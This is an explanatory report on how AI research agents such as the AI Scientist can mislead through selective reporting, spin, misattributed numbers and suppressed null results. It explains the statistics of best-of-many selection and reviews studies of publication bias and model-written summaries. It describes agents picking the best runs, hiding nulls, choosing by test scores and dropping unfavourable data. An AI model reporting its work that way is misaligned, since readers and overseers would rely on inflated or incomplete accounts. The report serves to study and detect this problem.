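# Selective reporting, spin and suppressed null results by AI research agents

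## How AI research agents work and how their reports can mislead

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans and runs experiments and writes up the results with little or no human help. The first agents to cover the whole path from idea to finished paper appeared in 2024. Most of them do research on machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program that the agent can write and run by itself. Their papers resemble those of human researchers and have some of the same faults. Selective reporting means choosing which runs, measures or analyses to report based on their results. Spin is wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant, even if every number is correct. A null result is the outcome of a completed test that found no effect, or none distinguishable from noise. Authors suppress it when they leave it out of the paper or never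 write the paper.

These faults matter more when nobody watched the work. A colleague can ask a human analyst where a number came from, but *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it. They may still rely on the report when deciding to fund a project or adopt a method.

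### One automated run, step by step

The best-documented research agent is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a version that edits a starting program written by humans. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that writes its own code from scratch, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, described both. The system uses ordinary commercial language models, and Sakana contributed the chain of steps that connects them.

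At the start of a run, the model receives a topic and proposes hypotheses, each with an experimental plan. It then searches a database of published papers and discards any idea too close to existing work. This filter removes replications, so the agent's reports will not include failed attempts to reproduce earlier results.

The agent then writes code and runs experiments. The 2024 version plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. If a program crashes or exceeds its time limit, the agent receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. Many ideas fail at this stage. Of 51 ideas that the model GPT-4o produced for one starting program, 41 passed the novelty check, 17 completed their experiments and 16 became papers. A person reading one of those papers would not learn about the 35 ideas that were dropped.

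The later version searches more widely. It builds a tree of experiments, in which each node is one program with its results, in four stages: a basic prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations (repeat experiments with one component changed or removed). The published settings allow 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others. The system labels a node "buggy" if its code crashes, or if the code finishes but a second, image-reading model flags the plots as unclear or misleading. A completed test can therefore get the same label as a crash because a plot lacks a legend, at least until the system repairs it.

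A language model chooses which working nodes to develop further, based on performance figures, training curves and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage it picks the best node, and the next stage builds only on that one, so most results are dropped at this point. The system repeats the chosen experiment with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a program), which gives an average and a spread for that experiment but no new information about the rejected ones. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, call the resulting distortion post-hoc selection bias. They found that the selection step in this system, and in another, Agent Laboratory, had access to scores on the test data, which good practice in machine learning reserves for one final check. The best of many noisy scores is too high on average, so choosing by test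 score inflates the result reported in the paper.

The model that writes the paper works from plots and from summaries written by another model, not from the tree itself. In the 2024 version it received a file of notes, and the plotting script drew only the runs that the agent had entered in a list of labels. Each handover can lose a result or attach a number to the wrong run. Sakana instructs the writing model to represent the results accurately and not to invent any, and its instructions for the workshop where it tested the system list negative findings as valid contributions. But the model is also told to discuss "partial successes or lessons learned" where a method brings no clear improvement, and in a later editing round to remove figures that "do not effectively communicate meaningful patterns". A null result usually looks like a flat line, so its figure is an obvious candidate for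 removal.

One early paper had the opposite problem and reported every experiment the agent had run. In 2024, Lu and colleagues listed this among the paper's flaws, saying that standard papers do not present intermediate results.

In the last step, another language model grades the manuscript by the guidelines of a major conference, using only the PDF. In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues compared this reviewer with real decisions to accept or reject, and it matched them about as well as one panel of human reviewers matches another (a balanced accuracy of 69% against 66%, where guessing gives 50%). But human reviewers also mostly judge the paper alone, so a good grade from either is weak evidence that the experiments happened as described.

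People can do some of the selecting too. Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI Scientist papers to a 2025 workshop, and one passed peer review. To choose the three, they picked three of about forty generated ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and took the best manuscript for each idea. They disclosed this and explained that they wanted to learn whether the system could produce one passing paper, not how often it would. The paper that passed reported a negative result, and the workshop was devoted to negative results. A paper takes about 15 hours to produce, and running the system many times is cheap. Jeff Clune, one of the designers, put the cost at around $140 per paper in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

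Newer agents often have no fixed pipeline. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine general-purpose agents a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for a follow-up study. They set no time limit and restarted each agent whenever it ended its session, for up to five rounds, until it judged its submission complete. Such an agent still chooses which runs to keep and which to mention, but it does so as it works, so nobody can find these choices by reading the system's design.

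### Failed runs, null results and inconclusive results

An invented experiment shows how the terms differ. An agent tests whether adding a penalty term during training makes a small text classifier more accurate. It trains the classifier with and without the penalty under ten random seeds, using only a tenth of the training data to save time. Two of the ten pairs of runs crash. In the other eight, the penalty changes accuracy by +2.1, +0.9, +0.6, +0.2, −0.1, −0.5, −0.9 and −1.5 percentage points. Average accuracy rises by 0.1 points, from 81.4% to 81.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the change, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from −0.8 to +1.0 points.

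The two crashed pairs are failed runs. A run fails if it crashes, the agent abandons it, or its output is unusable. Failed runs give no information about the hypothesis.

The eight completed pairs together give a null result, which is informative. If the theory behind the penalty predicted a gain of three points, these data are strong evidence against it. If the agent had stopped after two pairs with the same scatter, the interval would have extended about ten points in either direction. That result would have been inconclusive, meaning the test was too small or too noisy to tell an effect from no effect. Whether a result is null or inconclusive depends on the size of effect that matters, so even eight pairs are inconclusive for someone who would value a gain of half a point.

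An agent may mistake a null result for a bug and keep changing the code until the number improves, or it may present a crash as evidence that a method does not work.

### The same experiment reported in six ways

Suppose the agent had also trained a larger classifier with the penalty in an earlier trial, and that classifier had scored 84.2%. The agent's paper on the small classifier could then contain any of these sentences.

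| Kind of report | Sentence in the paper | What the agent's files contain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "On a tenth of the training data, the penalty changed accuracy by +0.1 points on average over eight seeds (95% interval −0.8 to +1.0). Two further pairs crashed." | The same |
| Fabrication | "Over twenty seeds, the penalty raised accuracy by 1.8 points." | Ten seeds, and no such average |
| Misattributed number | "With the penalty, the small classifier reaches 84.2%." | 84.2% as the score of the larger classifier |
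| Selective reporting | "Over three seeds, the penalty raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average, with a gain every time." | Five more completed pairs, with an average change of −0.6 |
| Omission | "The penalty changed accuracy by +0.1 points on average over eight seeds." | A training set cut to a tenth, and two crashes |
| Spin | "The penalty shows promise, with gains of up to 2.1 points." | Eight pairs with an average change of +0.1 |

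Fabrication is reporting a number the agent never produced or an experiment it never ran. A misattributed number is a real number from the agent's files, reported for the wrong experiment, measure or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress the difference because each problem needs a different check. A check that only searches the files for the number will pass a misattributed one. In one real submission, they found the reported value 0.1000 at 24 places in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting, not a result. A number missing from the files may still be genuine, since the agent could have computed it without saving it.

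Omission here means leaving out a fact that readers need in order to judge the result, whatever the reason. The cut in training data is an example, since the agent made it for speed before any result was known. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they tested did something similar, using only part of the supplied data or data they had made up, without disclosing it in the paper. Selective reporting is narrower, because what is included depends on the results. It therefore pushes the reported effect in one direction, while an omission made for other reasons may push it in either direction or have no effect on it.

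Spin reports the evidence but describes it too favourably. The paper with the promising penalty might print all eight differences in an appendix, where a reader could work out the average. In practice the categories occur together, as when a favourable sentence in the abstract rests on a favourable choice of seeds. None of them requires an intention to deceive. A pipeline that passes only the best node to the writing model will report selectively even if every model in it follows its instructions.

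### Why the paper alone does not settle it

The selectively reported sentence is true, since the agent did train the classifier under those three seeds and accuracy did rise each time. It misleads readers who assume the agent tried no other seeds. If the penalty had no effect, accuracy would rise by luck in all of three runs one time in eight, but in at least three of eight runs about 85% of the time. The sentence is therefore some evidence that the penalty works if the agent did only three runs and almost none if it did eight, but it leaves out the total number of runs.

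An honest agent that ran three seeds and saw three gains could write the same paper as one that reported selectively, so careful reading cannot tell them apart. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether pieces of automated research contained faults such as post-hoc selection. It was right 51% of the time when given only the final paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

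The run record is everything an agent leaves behind that others can use to check its paper, including logs, code and result files. A transcript records the agent's actions and written reasoning step by step. It can show that the agent dropped a run and sometimes the reason it gave, although a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its choice.

One submission can hold thousands of recorded values, so auditors often have it read by an LLM judge, a language model that grades a paper or checks it against a rubric. The judge in *Into the Unknown*, for example, answered fixed questions about each submission with access to the paper, code and logs. Such verdicts depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model in a different set-up regrade 30 of those submissions, it passed twice as many as the original judge had.

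All of this assumes that the records are available. Of the 24 working systems examined in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. For most of them, then, an outsider can study the code and still not know how many experiments the agent ran before choosing which ones to report.

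## How choosing among runs turns noise into a finding

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, and the excess grows with the number of runs. Most machine learning scores are noisy because the same method scores differently under different random seeds. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), the best and worst accuracy across 10,000 seeds differed by nearly 2 percentage points, more than computer-vision researchers commonly treat as significant. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-improvement method based on majority voting changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points under three seeds. The average change is close to zero, but a paper that gave only the first seed would report a gain of four points.

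### The best of ten runs

Suppose an agent tests a method whose true score equals the baseline's. It runs the method ten times, and each result is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. Any single result is an unbiased estimate of the true score, but the highest of the ten is biased upward, since it falls below the true score only if all ten do, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. On average, the highest result is 1.54s above the true score. The average excess is 0.56s for the best of two runs, 0.85s for three and 1.16s for five.

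Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this bias for business decisions, where a manager picks the option with the highest estimated value and is disappointed on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures and gives a short proof that the bias is never negative, whatever the shape of the noise. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does, and the best option's estimate is off by zero on average.

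The figure of 1.54s assumes independent runs of equal merit. The bias is smaller if all ten runs use the same small test set, because they share part of the error and that part does not affect which run scores highest. The bias also shrinks when the options really differ. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and overshoots by 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Their original paper had put the overshoot at 0.22. So trying many settings does find better ones, but the winner's score is still too high.

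Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect on 2,047 public tabular datasets using AUC, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Reporting the best of ten seeds instead of their mean raised AUC by 0.045 on average. In a second experiment, the gain for random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, was 0.012 for the best of five seeds and 0.026 for the best of a hundred. This 2.2-fold increase matches the normal calculation. Logistic regression showed no inflation because it produces the same model under every seed. The inflation also shrank with more data, from 0.137 on samples of 50 rows to 0.005 on samples of 10,000. Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to images and text.

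### Several datasets

Papers often test a method on several datasets and report the average score. Whether averaging protects against luck depends on how the agent chose the runs. Suppose the agent runs the useless method ten times on each of k datasets, with the same noise s on every dataset.

If the agent picks the best of ten runs separately for each dataset, each of the k scores is too high by 1.54s on average, and so is their mean. If it instead picks the run with the highest average score over all the datasets, the noise in each average is only s/√k, so the bias is 1.54s/√k. With s = 0.5 points and k = 4, the useless method appears to gain 0.77 points under the first procedure and about 0.38 under the second.

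Picking separately for each dataset also makes the false gain look consistent. The useless method will score above its true value on all four datasets more than 99% of the time. The average gain varies little between attempts (its standard deviation is about 0.15 points), so a second agent that followed the same procedure would seem to confirm the first agent's result.

Taking the best of ten runs for the baseline too cancels the bias only if both methods are equally noisy. Otherwise, as *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns, choosing by the maximum can favour the more variable method over the better one. If two equally good methods have noise of 1 point and 0.5 points, the noisier one will appear 0.77 points better on average.

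Averaging over several seeds does not prevent a false finding if the agent chose the seeds by their scores. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulated this by drawing ten runs of one method at random, labelling the top three "proposed method" and using three random runs of the same method as the baseline. With normal noise, the mean of the top three of ten runs is, on average, about 1.07 standard deviations above the method's true mean, yet a paper could truthfully report it as an average over three seeds.

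### What hidden nulls do to a reader

Hidden null results also mislead readers about whether there is any effect at all. Suppose 20% of the methods an agent tries work. Its test gives a positive result for 80% of the methods that work (the test's power) and for 10% of those that do not (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 methods, 160 of the 200 that work test positive, as do 80 of the 800 that do not. A reader who sees one positive report should therefore believe it with probability 160/240, or 67%.

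Suppose the agent ran the same test two more times, got a null result each time and left both out. A method that works gives a null 20% of the time, so on average only 6.4 of the 160 working methods would produce two. A useless method gives a null 90% of the time, so 64.8 of the 80 useless methods would. The probability that the method works is therefore 6.4/71.2, or about 9%. The positive result multiplies the odds that the method works by 8 and each null multiplies them by 2/9, so two nulls more than cancel one positive. This calculation assumes the three tests are independent. If they share data, their random errors are correlated and each further result counts for less.

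A crash would leave the 67% probability unchanged, provided that programs for useless methods crash no more often than others. An inconclusive test would change it only slightly. If the extra test had 20% power instead of 80%, a null result would lower the probability to 64%. Leaving out null results from well-powered tests distorts the probability much more.

A reader may know that the agent ran three tests and would have reported any positive one, but not know how the other two came out. At least one of three tests is positive for 99% of working methods, but also for 27% of useless ones. Given the positive report, the probability that the method works is then 48%.

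Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, apply Bayes' rule to the agent's choice of analysis. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. They correct it by multiplying it by a selection multiplier, which is the rate at which the agent reports an analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the observed one, divided by the rate at which it reports that analysis overall. An agent that ignores the results when choosing has a multiplier of 1. In one of their examples, an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, a fairly mild preference for small p-values, and this raises the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test to 9.75%. They estimate a real agent's multiplier by rerunning the agent many times on random parts of the data.

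### When selection is legitimate

Researchers often choose among runs, and most of this does no harm. In machine learning, they usually split the data into three parts. They train models on the first, choose among them by their scores on the second (the validation data), and score the chosen model once on the third (the test data). The chosen model's validation score is too high for the reasons above, but its luck on the validation data does not carry over to the test data, so its test score is not inflated. Luo and colleagues point out that this protection ends when a system sees the test score and then refines or replaces the method.

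Roth found that, without the protection, choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and still by 0.039 on samples of 10,000 rows. Some of this gain was real improvement, since the comparison was with a configuration picked at random. Roth attributes the gain that remains on large datasets to real differences between the configurations. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) points out that the best observed score is a biased estimate of the score to expect from the best classifier.

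Choosing a seed can be legitimate too. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats the seed as one more setting to tune when the aim is to get the best model out of an architecture. A clean test score then describes only the chosen model and does not show that the method is better in general. For comparing families of models, the paper recommends training many versions of each and varying all their settings, not only the seed.

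A second safeguard is to run a fresh test, with new data or new seeds, after choosing among runs. Gunsilius and colleagues, in their main simulation, gave agents data from an invented trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. They asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect (p of 0.05 or less) on 97 of 99 such datasets, and three other models did so on 54% to 88%. The selection multiplier is the factor by which a reported p-value must be multiplied to correct for selection. Where it could be estimated for GPT-6-Luna, its median was 19, which would turn a reported p-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

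They also took analysis programs that GPT-6-Luna had written in a companion experiment and ran them on new data with no effect. These programs found a significant effect in only 4.1% to 5.9% of the new datasets, about what a 5% test should give. The false findings in the main simulation therefore came from the choice of analysis, and rerunning the chosen analyses on new data would have exposed nearly all of them. But new data cannot correct a poor choice of analysis. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time. The agents' chosen analyses, run on new data, reached significance 68% of the time, partly because on 12 of 99 datasets the agent had picked an outcome that the programme did not affect.

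When there is no new data, the agent can disclose how many attempts it made and how they came out. A reader can then apply the Bayesian calculation, or a standard correction such as Bonferroni's, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. But the correction needs a list of analyses fixed before anyone saw the data, as in preregistration. An agent usually counts only the tests it ran, while a valid list would also include those it would have tried if the data had looked different. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol reanalyse a well-known study of minimum wages. The agent counted 26 analyses, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The researchers' correction, based on rerunning the agent, gave a p-value of 0.053.

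Disclosures also need to appear where readers will see them. In the trials with no effect, most agents corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, but across the four models, the opening paragraphs gave the corrected p-value for only 7% to 25% of those findings.

### Why cheap reruns make the problem larger

People also select results, but they have less time to produce alternatives. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that human time and expertise used to limit the number of plausible analyses, and that agents can produce another with almost no effort. They told two agents to analyse the same health survey with opposite goals, using only defensible methods. One found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms of depression (p = 0.0006), and the other found no association (p = 0.855).

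In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Another language model checked summaries of the reported analyses for major errors, and 86% passed. Such a check doesn't protect against selection, because the reported analysis can be sound on its own.

The table extends the earlier calculations to more attempts. It assumes independent tests and an agent that reports a positive result whenever it gets one.

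| Attempts | Average excess of the best score | Chance that a useless method gives at least one positive | Probability that a reported method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 27% | 48% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 65% | 28% |
| 20 | 1.87s | 88% | 22% |
| 100 | 2.51s | over 99.9% | 20% |

The excess in the score grows slowly with more attempts, but a positive report quickly loses its value as evidence. After 100 attempts, the reader is back at the 20% they started with. A person who needs a week for each experiment may stop after three, while an agent can make 100 attempts with little effort. Ding and colleagues add that a typical pipeline doesn't record the comparisons it discards, so the number of attempts, shown in the first column, may be lost.

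Some agents rerun training to get a better score, and the people who use them may encourage it. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff compare versions of a product. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended dropping the data from unfavourable days.

Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can also try to refute it with almost no effort, so authors have less excuse for leaving such attempts out. Similarly, an agent that has already made ten runs can report their average with no more work than reporting the best one. The average is unbiased, and its standard error is 0.32 times the standard deviation of a single run.

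## Publication bias in the papers that language models learn from

Human researchers also leave out null results, and language models learn to write about science partly from their papers. AI research agents may therefore report favourably because their models imitate a literature in which most experiments seem to work. There is strong evidence that the literature is skewed, but much weaker evidence that models acquire the skew from their training text.

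### Null results in human science

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to write up and publish positive results more often than null ones. Measuring it requires a list of all the studies carried out, including unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs, because companies seeking approval must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to it. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for journal articles on the same trials.

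| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked more effective in the journals, where the average difference between drug and placebo was 32% larger than in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the excess ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held the articles back or editors had rejected them.

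*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but 23 of these appeared in articles that combined several trials, leaving nine wholly unpublished. Only 5% of the pooled articles came to a negative conclusion, always about safety. One trial of the drug duloxetine appeared in 44 publications. This repetition matters because a language model's training text may include one trial dozens of times and another not at all.

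Reporting has since improved. A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with the FDA's verdict and six did not appear at all. The remaining two appeared only in a pooled analysis, which departed from the original plan for handling dropouts and came out positive. The share of unsuccessful trials reported accurately rose from 11% (4 of 37, by the follow-up's slightly different count of the older trials) to 47%. The journals' exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. Turner and colleagues think rules on registering trials and reporting their results, introduced from 2005 onwards, played a major role, though they allow that reporting might have improved anyway. A language model's training text therefore mixes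 papers from periods with different reporting habits.

In the social sciences, null results go unpublished mostly because researchers never write them up. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments that a US programme had run for researchers between 2002 and 2012. The programme reviewed every proposal and required samples large enough to detect an effect, so poor design and inconclusive data are unlikely reasons for a study to go unpublished. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Of the null results they did write up, more than half were published, which was not significantly different from the share for strong results.

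Franco and colleagues also classified emails from 26 researchers who had got null results and not written them up. Fifteen believed that a null result had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses with data from smaller, less representative samples.

Published null results often come with spin. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) searched 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006 and found 72 whose main outcome was clearly identified and not statistically significant. Two readers checked each of the 72 for spin, meaning wording that stressed a benefit or drew attention away from the main result, whatever the author's motive. They found it in 18% of the titles, 38% of the abstracts'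 results sections and 58% of the abstracts' conclusions.

A language model could learn to spin from abstracts like those behind the last figure. It first learns by predicting the next words of a text, and in these abstracts a non-significant main result led to a favourable conclusion more often than to a plain one. A model that predicted them well would therefore write the favourable conclusion. Missing papers, by contrast, only make null results rarer in the text. But none of these samples covers machine learning, the field in which most AI research agents work.

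### Models rarely propose that nothing will happen

An agent's choice of hypothesis affects how it interprets the result. A null result is a failure if the agent predicted an improvement, but a confirmation if it predicted no difference.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared language models' hypotheses with those of scientists. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's hypotheses and, separately, its background and the puzzle it addressed. The researchers gave the background and puzzle to 26 models, which proposed their own hypotheses. They invited the papers' authors to rate five of these proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to pursue each. Of the 6,749 scientists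 who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The finding about null hypotheses doesn't depend on the ratings. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise explicit claims of no effect, no difference or no relationship, and ran it on human and model hypotheses. Humans seldom made such claims, and every model made them even less often, including two "deep research" systems that could search the web. The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses.

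Some features of the design may have widened the gap. The instructions asked the models for "publishable" hypotheses. A model that had learned that null results are hard to publish would avoid them for that reason alone, even if it could propose them. The puzzles also tended to assume an effect. One example asks why loans to groups have higher repayment rates than loans to individuals, and a null hypothesis would not explain that difference. The researchers also discarded puzzles that resembled the authors' own hypotheses too closely, to stop those hypotheses leaking to the models. They give "does A increase B?" as the type of question that causes this problem, but a null hypothesis is a natural answer to that type of question.

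The human hypotheses also came from finished papers. An author who finds no effect can rewrite the introduction so that the paper seems to have expected none, while the models had no results to fit their hypotheses to. Running the same models with yes-or-no questions and without the word "publishable" would show how much of the gap remains.

A model that never proposes a null hypothesis might still report a null result accurately, so the study is more direct evidence about which experiments agents choose than about how they describe the outcome.

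### Null claims in published abstracts since 2022

Bao and colleagues also looked for an effect on the literature itself. They ran their classifier on every sentence of the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025, and counted the papers whose abstracts contained no null claim. On average, these made up 74% of papers in medicine and 77% in social science. An earlier study of political science also found 77%, using different methods. The share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but afterwards it rose sharply in both fields, more so in medicine.

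The researchers conclude that language models suppressed null claims, but their evidence is mainly the timing. They also measured how often papers in each field involved AI, but their detector only detects AI as a method or a topic, so it would miss papers in which ChatGPT was used only to polish the abstract. A more direct test would compare abstracts that show signs of model-assisted writing with similar abstracts from the same year that do not.

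A rough calculation shows how large the effect of such writing could be. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an estimate, based on characteristic word choices, that models helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. About 26% of medical abstracts normally contain a null claim. If models had removed every null claim from 13.5% of abstracts, the share without one would have risen by about 3.5 percentage points (0.135 × 26). A larger rise would require models to be used more widely than this minimum, or another cause.

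The classifier could contribute to the apparent drop in null results. Bao and colleagues trained it on 2,000 hypotheses written by a language model, half of them null. It labelled 99.5% of such examples correctly, but real abstracts are more varied. If researchers who use ChatGPT describe null results in less standard words than before, the classifier could miss null results that their abstracts still report.

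To show what the loss of null results would do to a field, Bao and colleagues built a simulation. In it, a study's result is the true effect plus noise with standard deviation σ, and a result below zero goes missing with probability s. The average of the surviving results is then too high by

σ · s·φ(z) / (1 − s·Φ(−z)),

where z is the true effect divided by σ, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. The number of studies doesn't appear in the formula, so doing more of them does not reduce the bias. With s = 0.98, the value they chose for fully automated research, the bias is 0.77σ when the true effect is zero but only 0.05σ when it is 2σ.

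They set s at 0.90 for human research, which gives a bias of 0.65σ at a true effect of zero, so most of the distortion is already present at the human rate. Their measure of knowledge in a fully automated field (1 minus its mean squared error) also shows most of the loss at the human rate. It is 0.76 if no results go missing, 0.53 at the human rate and 0.47 at the rate chosen for AI. These numbers follow from assumed rates, so they describe what suppression would do and are not evidence that models suppress more results than people do.

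### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Models also change the claims of papers they are asked to summarize. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models write 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They checked whether each summary broadened the original conclusion by dropping a limit on who or what the claim covered, turning a past-tense result into a general truth in the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation. One article reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

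Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised them, between 46 and 93 of the 100 summaries contained one, depending on the model and the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The model summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion, while the expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary.

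Overgeneralising a result does not necessarily make it look more positive. In one of the paper's examples, a trial had found that drinking caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns one trial's null result into a general null claim. The paper also uses a strict standard, under which changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as a broader conclusion. The study is good evidence that models drop limits and qualifications, but weaker evidence that they prefer positive findings.

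### Models that take spin at face value

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the preference for positive findings more directly. It used 30 pairs of abstracts about cancer trials whose main outcomes were not significant. Only one abstract in each pair contained spin. Each of 22 models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, and spin raised the rating by an average of 3.38 points. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, spin raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, that experiment had 300 clinicians, half of whom read an abstract with spin and half one without.

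Part of the models' reaction is reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract sometimes report different results. In one pair, the version with spin reported a detection rate of 14.4% against 11.4% in a subgroup of patients (p = 0.035, one-sided), while the plain version reported the non-significant comparison for all patients (p = 0.143). A reader who sees only the subgroup result has some reason to think better of the method. GPT-4o Mini rated its benefit at 7 after reading the first version and 3 after the second. But spin affected the clinicians much less, even though they read the same abstracts.

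Many of the models could recognise spin when asked, but they often did not allow for it when rating treatments unless prompted. On average, the models classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. Yet even models that were right more than 80% of the time rated treatments higher when the abstract contained spin. When Yun and colleagues told the models to check for spin first, this difference in ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14.

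The models also carried the spin into their plain-language rewrites of the abstracts. When three of the models rated the treatments from the rewrites alone, they still scored benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher if the original abstract had spin, depending on the model that did the rating. An AI research agent that reads published work before planning its experiments could pick up exaggerated expectations in the same way. This could happen even if its training text were unbiased, because the spin is in the paper it has just read.

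### Training text or human approval

Bao and colleagues attribute the shortage of null hypotheses to the training text. They argue that models never learn from failed experiments because the records stay in notebooks and rejected grant applications. They expect the shortage to last until developers train models on these records, replication archives and registered reports (articles that journals accept before anyone knows the results). The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

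Researchers could test whether the skew comes from the training text by training two copies of a small model on equal amounts of scientific text about the same subjects. One copy would get published abstracts unchanged, while the other would get abstracts with the spin removed, plus null results from trial registries in the proportion in which they occurred. After identical further training, both would write up the same completed experiments. If the skew comes from the text, the second copy should more often state null results plainly, and copies trained on mixtures of the two sets should fall in between.

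A cheaper test would compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the public version, which developers have also post-trained to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Researchers could give both versions the methods and results of trials with non-significant outcomes and have them write the conclusions. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, but they can do this by continuing the document. Boutron and colleagues' figure of 58% would serve as a rough human benchmark. If the base model spun its conclusions about that often, this would be evidence that it learned to spin from its training text. If only the public version did so, post-training would be the more likely cause.

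Bao and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee, and Yun and colleagues did not run either test. Bao and colleagues used only models that had already learned to follow instructions. Yun and colleagues came closest to comparing different training texts, because seven of their models were specialised for medicine. These detected spin about as well as general models with downloadable weights (63% against 64%). But the two groups also differed in size, design and post-training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training on more medical papers.

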